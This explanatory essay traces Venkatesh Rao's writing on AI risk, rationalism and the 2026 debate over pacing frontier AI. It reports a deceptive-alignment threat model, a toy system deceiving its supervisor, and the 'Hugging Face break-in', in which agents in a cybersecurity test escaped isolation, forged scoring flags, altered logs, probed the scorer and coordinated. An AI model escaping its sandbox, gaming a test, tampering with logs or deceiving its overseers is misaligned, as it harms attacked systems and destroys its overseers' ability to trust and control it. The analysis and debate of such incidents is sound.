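One of Rao's defenders on the forum complained that Rao's critics had not really engaged with him, and Byrnes had admitted to skimming the essay. The complaint is unfair to ukc10014, a pseudonymous writer with 18 years' experience in financial markets, who wrote a long LessWrong post titled *Responding to 'Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism'*. ukc10014 thought that Rao was widely read in the technology world and that his specific points deserved an answer.

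The post relied on two AI researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo, who had described how training could go wrong without assuming that a model feels anything. Developers reward a model for doing well on many kinds of tasks. Planning ahead and knowing what its trainers want to see both help it score well, so it might learn to behave well while people can check its work and pursue something else once they can't. At the time there were only early signs of this, such as a system in a toy environment that tried to deceive its human supervisor.

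ukc10014 also took issue with the phrase "normal engineering". Bridges tend to fail one at a time, and thermostats are simple. Trading algorithms are the closest match among Rao's examples, because financial markets are opaque and connected in ways that are hard to see, and the damage from a crash like the one in 2008 lasts for years. Engineers usually learn from a failure and then build a better version. They may not get the chance if the first serious failure is too widespread to recover from. Rao's list of ordinary risks does include nuclear weapons, which raise the same difficulty, so his category was never limited to things that people can safely learn about by trial and error.

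In the comments under Rao's essay, an opponent proposed a more modest scenario in which a program no cleverer than a human hacker copies itself and encrypts most of the world's hard disks. Rao said people had learned to deal with this kind of thing in reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. The commenter answered that the world could not just write up an incident report after losing nearly all its computers. Rao thought further debate would be as useless as one between creationists and evolutionists, and was content to let history decide.

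### A partial revision in 2023

Within months, Microsoft's Bing chatbot changed Rao's mind about text. In early 2023 the chatbot, known as Sydney, alarmed users by seeming manipulative, paranoid and hurt. *Text is All You Need* (Rao, 2023) responded by arguing that digested text is enough to produce personhood. Rao wrote that he had not suspected language was so rich. He defined a person as anything that another person sincerely treats as a person and that makes them feel treated as a person in return. A volleyball with a painted face doesn't qualify, because its owner knows that it is a game, but many of Sydney's users couldn't help responding to it as a person.

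Rao now thought that the text he had called a junk heap could support personhood and thinking, but not doubt, which requires noticing that words and the world may not match. He still held that the fullest kind of AI would need a body, and still considered LessWrong's ideas about alignment "not even wrong". That June he wrote about the Titan submersible, which had imploded after its builder took risks with the design to save money. In a passage reproduced by Bownds (2023) in *Managing the risks of AI in pragmatic ways*, Rao called AI risk very similar to such risks and dismissed "lurid theological conceptions" of it.

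He did not discuss what the new essay meant for the old one. If people can't help treating a chatbot as a person, the chatbot can influence them whether or not there is anything it is like to be one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

By 2026 language models had become agents that could operate computers and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a reply to Rao, ukc10014 had wondered whether a model could work out that someone had died, find the family's address and order flowers with a credit card, which is a simple task for today's agents.

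In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the evaluation group METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Rao (2026) discussed the case on 31 August in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses*. The essay appeared in a section of his newsletter that he writes with AI assistance, so some of its phrasing may not be his.

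Rao was most interested in the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be scored. To pass the test they had to obtain "flags", pieces of text meant to prove that they had exploited a weakness. They soon worked out how to produce valid flags without doing so. The real scorer didn't check how each agent had obtained its flag, but after reading the paper behind the test, the agents concluded that a hidden scorer would. Agents that had already seen an illicit flag described themselves as "poisoned", and large teams began altering logs and investigating the scorer.

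James Thurber's character Walter Mitty builds daydreams from real things around him, so when he is near a hospital he imagines he is a heroic surgeon. Rao thought the agents had done much the same with the scorer, except that they were skilled enough to act on the fantasy. He saw the habit in human commentators too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents as a civilization with its own Philip of Macedon. Zvi Mowshowitz had taken their cooperation as support for ideas that rationalists already held, and had partly excused the agents' false theory by arguing that a well-designed test would have had such a scorer. Rao objected that if both failed and successful predictions support a theory, no incident can count against it. In September he broadened the objection, complaining that rationalists put numbers on their uncertainty but seldom doubt their own concepts.

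He was also dissatisfied with the skeptics. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf had blamed poorly secured systems, and in November Thallam (2026) made much the same argument in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, saying that years-old security standards could have prevented recent testing failures at several leading labs. Rao agreed that the agents had used familiar techniques, but he compared them to ants, which lay trails with simple chemicals that nobody would call a chemical spill. He concluded that the agents had clearly made their own plans and had to some extent organized themselves, but that nobody had shown that they had invented an ultimate goal of their own.

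He warned both sides that good results don't prove the beliefs behind them are true, citing Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", in which a robot runs a space station perfectly because it worships the station's energy converter. Better security could prevent another break-in even if something new did happen in July, and rationalist precautions could work even if rationalists are wrong about superintelligence.

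The break-in counts against part of the 2022 essay. Rao had expected something like the stranger with the brick, and these agents were skilled, persistent and organized. But he had also said that a model with incoherent experience might form a fantastical picture of reality and act on it dangerously, which fairly describes agents hunting for a scorer that did not exist. The incident supports some commenters' worry about machines cooperating with copies of themselves, since METR judged that the group had reached some milestones that comparable agents would probably not have reached alone.

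Rao could answer that today's agents learn from more than scraped text. Developers also have them practice tasks on computers and reward them for succeeding, which is closer to the structured experience he had asked for. He had already granted that there might be something it was like to be AlphaGo Zero as it learned from its own games. But he would then be conceding Byrnes's point, because if agents needed that kind of practice to become effective, companies had every reason to provide it, and they have done so.

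The attack doesn't undermine Rao's claims about experience. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found a shared message board, and he was right that this shows a pattern of language and doesn't establish that anything felt excited. The attack went ahead whether or not the agents felt anything, so people can ask whether agents will do harm without first settling what it is like to be one. His view that ordinary engineering can handle the risk also remains plausible so far, since better isolation and monitoring might well have stopped the agents. But he had never said that ordinary risks were small, and within two weeks Rao (2026) published his own case for pacing frontier AI.

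He also proposed an experiment in which OpenAI would fix its security mistakes, give a large group of agents a safe shared message board and separate, difficult tasks, and see whether they organize themselves again. If they did, poor security would explain how the agents got out but not why they worked together. Four years earlier, Rao had thought that talk of a machine's intentions was too confused to investigate.

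## Rao sets out his objections to rationalist reasoning and his own case for pacing AI

On 17 September 2026, less than three weeks after writing about the Hugging Face break-in, Rao published *EA Safety*, a long essay against the rationalist movement and its allies. He had until then left the disagreement "largely unlitigated" because he thought writing could be cruel and usually kept an idea to himself when it might hurt a friend.

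Rao made his objections public because he now thought the movement was too big to ignore. Its institutions were shaping the future of AI, and he wanted something to act as a check on them. His subtitle was "EA [effective altruism] promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." It adapts an old programmers' joke about people who use a clever tool to solve a problem and end up with a second one.

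Veit (2026) noted in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism* that conservative activists on X had already made effective altruists a sudden favorite target that month. Rao, by contrast, thought the movement's stated aims were mostly good and wanted to know why reasonable aims had led to such strange results.

### The "EA formation"

Rao used the term "EA formation" for something wider than either rationalism or effective altruism. It covers the connected world of philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions), research on existential risk, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. He thought it pointless to argue about who belongs, since there is no formal membership. He cared about whether a recognizable set of ideas and methods had formed a person and now guided what that person did.

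He offered one explanation for both the EA movement's extremes and its influence on how people think about the ethics of AI. In his view, its members reason about morality in an unusually abstract and formal way, with little empirical evidence, and try to apply the same method to every question. He thought they also feel an unusually strong duty to act on their conclusions. Many philosophers reach odd conclusions without changing how they live, but people in the EA movement change careers, found institutions and move money.

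Rao's charge of weak empiricism best fits arguments about the distant future and about machines that nobody has built yet, where there is little to measure. It fits other work less well. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose criticism of effective altruists Veit quotes at length, praises their older work on malaria, deworming and cash transfers because it demonstrably saves lives at low cost. He complains that many of them lost interest in it and became obsessed with AI. Some AI safety work is also closely empirical. METR's investigation of the July break-in, for example, examined what the agents had done.

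A simpler possible explanation for the movement's influence is that rationalists were worrying about AI in the 2000s, when few other people were. Once AI became powerful, companies and governments needed people who had already thought about its dangers, and rationalists were available. This could have happened whether their style of reasoning was good or bad.

### Doubt inside a model and doubt about it

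Rao's main objection was that rationalists readily said they were 60% confident of something rather than 80%, but were much less willing to doubt the premises behind such numbers, including what counts as valuable, which futures matter, what evidence to accept and who gets to set the priorities. Doubting those premises might mean admitting that people from another culture or discipline, or someone with practical knowledge, had noticed something that the rationalists' model could not represent at all. The forester in Rao's legibility essay had the same problem, because he had figures for timber but none for anything else in the forest.

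Rao was especially concerned about values that people can't measure on a single scale. Suppose a town has to choose between building a hospital and keeping an old cemetery. It can estimate how many lives the hospital would save, but it may have no sensible way to say how many lives the cemetery is worth. Rao thought that rationalists see such a case as a problem for better analysis to solve, while he saw it as a reason to limit how much their kind of analysis decides. A rationalist can reply that the town will choose anyway, that its choice puts an implicit value on the cemetery, and that it is better to state this value openly so people can argue with it. This is a strong reply, but it assumes that the choice reveals such a value. The residents may have voted, or kept a promise to the families, without comparing the two.

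Rao brought up Perry's mock "epistemic status" because he thought rationalists took their displays of doubt too seriously. He borrowed Immanuel Kant's image of humanity as crooked timber and said that the effective altruism (EA) movement did not seem to know that it was crooked too. Perry's joke is a little unfair to epistemic statuses, since a writer who admits to being 60% sure tells readers more than most writers do.

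Rationalists do have a way to put doubt about a model into numbers. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a proposed law will reduce the danger from AI. A forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is sound, and without the model would have said 50%. The forecaster combines the two:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 56% + 15% = 71%

With only 30% trust in the model, the answer would be 59%. The less the forecaster trusts the model, the closer the answer gets to the 50% they would have given without it.

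Scott Alexander made this point on LessWrong in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), sixteen years before Rao's essay. Alexander imagined an election model that put the incumbent's chance of winning above 999,999,999 in a billion. Nobody should be that confident, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion. If a reader is 99% sure the model is right and would otherwise put the incumbent's chance at 50%, the combined estimate is about 99.5%. The chance of an upset rises from less than one in a billion to about one in 200, almost entirely because the model might be wrong.

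Alexander also anticipated the more general complaint. In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), he objected that critics kept warning rationalists about mistakes they had been discussing for years. The skulls in the title belonged to earlier movements that had trusted in reason and failed. The two posts show that Rao was wrong if he meant that rationalists had never noticed the problem. They had noticed it early and found a partial remedy that prevents some serious overconfidence.

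Rao could answer that the 70% and the 50% also depend on a frame that somebody chose. Adding doubt about the 70% does not help. If the forecaster's trust in the model might equally well be 50% or 90%, the two results are 65% and 77%, which again average 71%. The arithmetic is correct, and a rationalist would add that the wider range still matters because it may justify more research before deciding. But someone with very deep doubts about the model could still report the same number as someone with hardly any.

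The 71% also covers only the kind of harm that the model measures. If the model measures danger in deaths, and a critic worries that the law would leave a few companies in control of AI, adjusting the 80% won't account for that worry. The forecaster can reasonably estimate that risk separately, but only once someone has thought of it. Someone then has to decide how much concentrated power a given number of avoided deaths would justify, and people with different values may refuse to make that comparison.

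The calculation gives rationalists a better forecast and something definite to act on, but Rao's objection is a reason not to let any single forecast decide too much. A foundation that accepted his objection might leave part of its budget to people who choose projects in other ways, or let the people affected by a project veto it. It is hard to say how much of the budget to set aside, though, and Rao's warning applies to every way of seeing the world, including his own. A rationalist could fairly ask him how much weight to give the warning in a particular case, and any definite answer would be very similar to the 70%.

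No rationalist seems to have published a detailed reply to *EA Safety* by early December 2026. Defenders of effective altruism were responding to other critics, as Veit was to Caplan, and those critics wanted incompatible things. Caplan thought the harm from effective altruists' efforts to restrain AI would probably outweigh all the good they had done. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thought the movement was too close to AI companies, and too open to handing the future to AI, to lead the resistance. Rao shared Williams's concern that the movement and the industry had become closely linked, but he had just taken a position on the speed of AI that neither Williams nor Caplan held.

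### An accelerationist case for slowing down

By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops progress and restarts it later, perhaps in a worse position. Pacing means choosing a speed, going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice, so its opponents attack proposals nobody has made and its supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

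Pacing AI gained powerful backers just before Rao's essay appeared. Reece (2026) reported in *Pacing the frontier* on 12 September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a call to pace the frontier, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Reece, who preferred OpenAI's products, thought the agreement "feels big" because the two men agree on so little.

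The next day, in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) supported pacing on accelerationist grounds. This was unexpected because accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible and usually oppose calls to slow down. Rao's subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular with soldiers, who learn to handle a weapon without fumbling before they try to do it quickly. On this view, going slower now allows AI to get further later.

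Whether that works depends on how much delay haste causes. A laboratory that makes 10 units of progress a month but has two accidents in two years, each shutting it down for six months, would make 120 units. A more careful laboratory that makes 7 units a month without stopping would make 168. But if each accident shut the first laboratory down for only one month, it would make 220. The accelerationist case therefore needs evidence that accidents, public anger or badly made laws would cause long delays.

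Rao's slogan fits his earlier view that AI risk is an ordinary engineering problem. An engineer can slow the expansion of a chemical plant until its valves are reliable without attributing intentions to the plant. Rao could therefore support pacing while still thinking that most talk of superintelligence was hyperanthropomorphism.

Most supporters of pacing had other reasons. *Should we pace AI self improvement* (Noahpinion, 2026) identified three claims implied in the employees' letter: that the leading companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that the ability to slow it down is a good protection. Someone who accepted Rao's slogan could doubt the first claim and still want a slower pace, because an AI product can cause a damaging accident long before it can automate AI research.

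Rationalists who support pacing mostly want to avoid a disaster from which there is no recovery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued that anyone who expects enough progress has to put survival and human control first. In the example of the two laboratories, such a disaster is like an accident that closes the first one for good. Its earlier monthly output no longer matters, and even a small chance of such an accident may justify a long delay. Mowshowitz also pointed out that when the letter's opponents say they want AI to go "fast", they mean fast by historical standards only. A pace that a rationalist calls slow may therefore be as fast as an ordinary accelerationist hopes to go.

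The supporters also disagree about how much slowing is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responded to a second essay by Amodei, who still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Lifland wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, Lifland thought the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

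Amodei's second essay was closer to Rao's engineering outlook, at least as Mowshowitz (2026) described it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz called its opening the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the idea that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly, and complained that Amodei asserted this but hardly argued for it. ukc10014 had made a similar complaint about Rao's "normal engineering". Careful work may not be enough, even though it is better than careless work. The range of views from Amodei to Lifland also fits poorly with Rao's idea of a single EA formation. Both men are close to the world he described and share a way of thinking, but they arrived at different policies.

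The technology analyst Ben Thompson was suspicious of pacing on commercial grounds. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he accepted that the laboratories were sincere but noted that a slowdown would also suit them, since models were improving so quickly that problems were piling up. Rao's slogan presents the same fact more favorably. Time to catch up with its own inventions is useful to a company and may be useful to everyone else. Like Rao, Thompson distrusted people who claim to foresee the future, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that humanity should be trusted to work things out as it went along. Doubt about forecasts does not settle how fast to go, because it can justify either leaving people free to experiment or keeping the experiments small.

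Anyone who wants pacing also has to say who will set the pace. Mowshowitz accepted that some group would have to choose a path for everyone, and that there were good reasons to worry about this. Rao's own writing gave him reason to worry too. Four days after he endorsed pacing, he asked in *EA Safety* who was entitled to set priorities for AI, and in 2010 he had shown what can happen when planners redesign a forest from above.

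### Intelligence as bullion

Rao returned to the question of elites in October with *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026), which compared panic about AI to the economic thinking that came before capitalism. He had been reading *The Relentless Revolution* (2010), in which the historian Joyce Appleby argues that capitalism was a cultural invention and not the inevitable result of an instinct to trade. It required people to give up mercantilism, the belief that wealth is limited and that one country's gain is another's loss. Rao took four mercantilist beliefs from Appleby and replaced "wealth" with "intelligence" in them.

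| Mercantilists on wealth | "Cognitive mercantilists" on intelligence |
| --- | --- |
| Wealth is a fixed stock of land, produce and precious metal, and states should hoard it. | Intelligence is a fixed stock held in clever brains and what they produce, and states and companies should hoard it. |
| The poor are unruly, and elites must govern them for their own good. | Less intelligent people can't safely think for themselves, and clever people must regulate them. |
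| Supply is what matters, and only the rich are real consumers. | The supply of intelligence is what matters, and most people passively take what experts provide. |
| Most people are fit only for farm work, and without it they would be useless mouths to feed. | Most people are fit only for low-grade mental work, and automation would leave billions of useless minds. |

Rao was most interested in the last row. Around 80% of people once worked in inefficient farming, but in rich countries only a tiny minority farm now. The others took up other useful work and had far more to eat. Rao can barely keep a houseplant alive, but he can buy food from all over the world. He expected AI to have a similar effect, with most people using a great deal of intelligence they had no part in producing.

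He also took from Appleby the idea that new desires helped create capitalism. Before the Industrial Revolution, ordinary Britons acquired a taste for tobacco, tea, sugar and colorful Indian cottons. They went from working about 250 days a year to about 300, and much of the increase was voluntary, because they wanted things that only the rich had been able to afford. Historians sometimes call this the industrious revolution, and a mercantilist who thought of the poor only as labor would not have predicted it.

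The essay was popular. On the archive page of Rao's newsletter, the first reader count beside it is 935, compared with 314 for *EA Safety* and 61 for the pacing essay. Its appeal is easy to understand because the comparison is vivid and hopeful. The comparison also fits some current behavior well, such as competition between countries and companies for a small number of talented researchers.

But the comparison with tea and cotton doesn't fit the rationalists' fear. They worry that machines will multiply intelligence very quickly and that nobody will be able to control the result. They don't think of intelligence as a fixed stock, so showing that it can be plentiful doesn't answer them. Tea and cotton also stay where people put them, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face made their own plans.

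The comparison works better against fears about jobs, but the history is only partly comforting. Britons could buy tea because employers wanted more of their labor. People who left farming found work that machines could not yet do, and Rao can buy food without growing any because other people pay him to think and write. If AI does the thinking too, people will need something else to sell, or a share of the income AI produces. Rao shows that they could benefit greatly from cheap intelligence, but the farming example doesn't explain how they would pay for it.

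Not everyone shared the new consumers' gains, either. Enslaved people on plantations produced much of the sugar and tobacco, and for them the revolution in desire was much worse than a zero-sum game. People also had centuries to move out of farming, while AI agents went from curiosities to capable workers in a few years. This difference in speed weakens Rao's optimism about jobs but supports his September case for going slowly.
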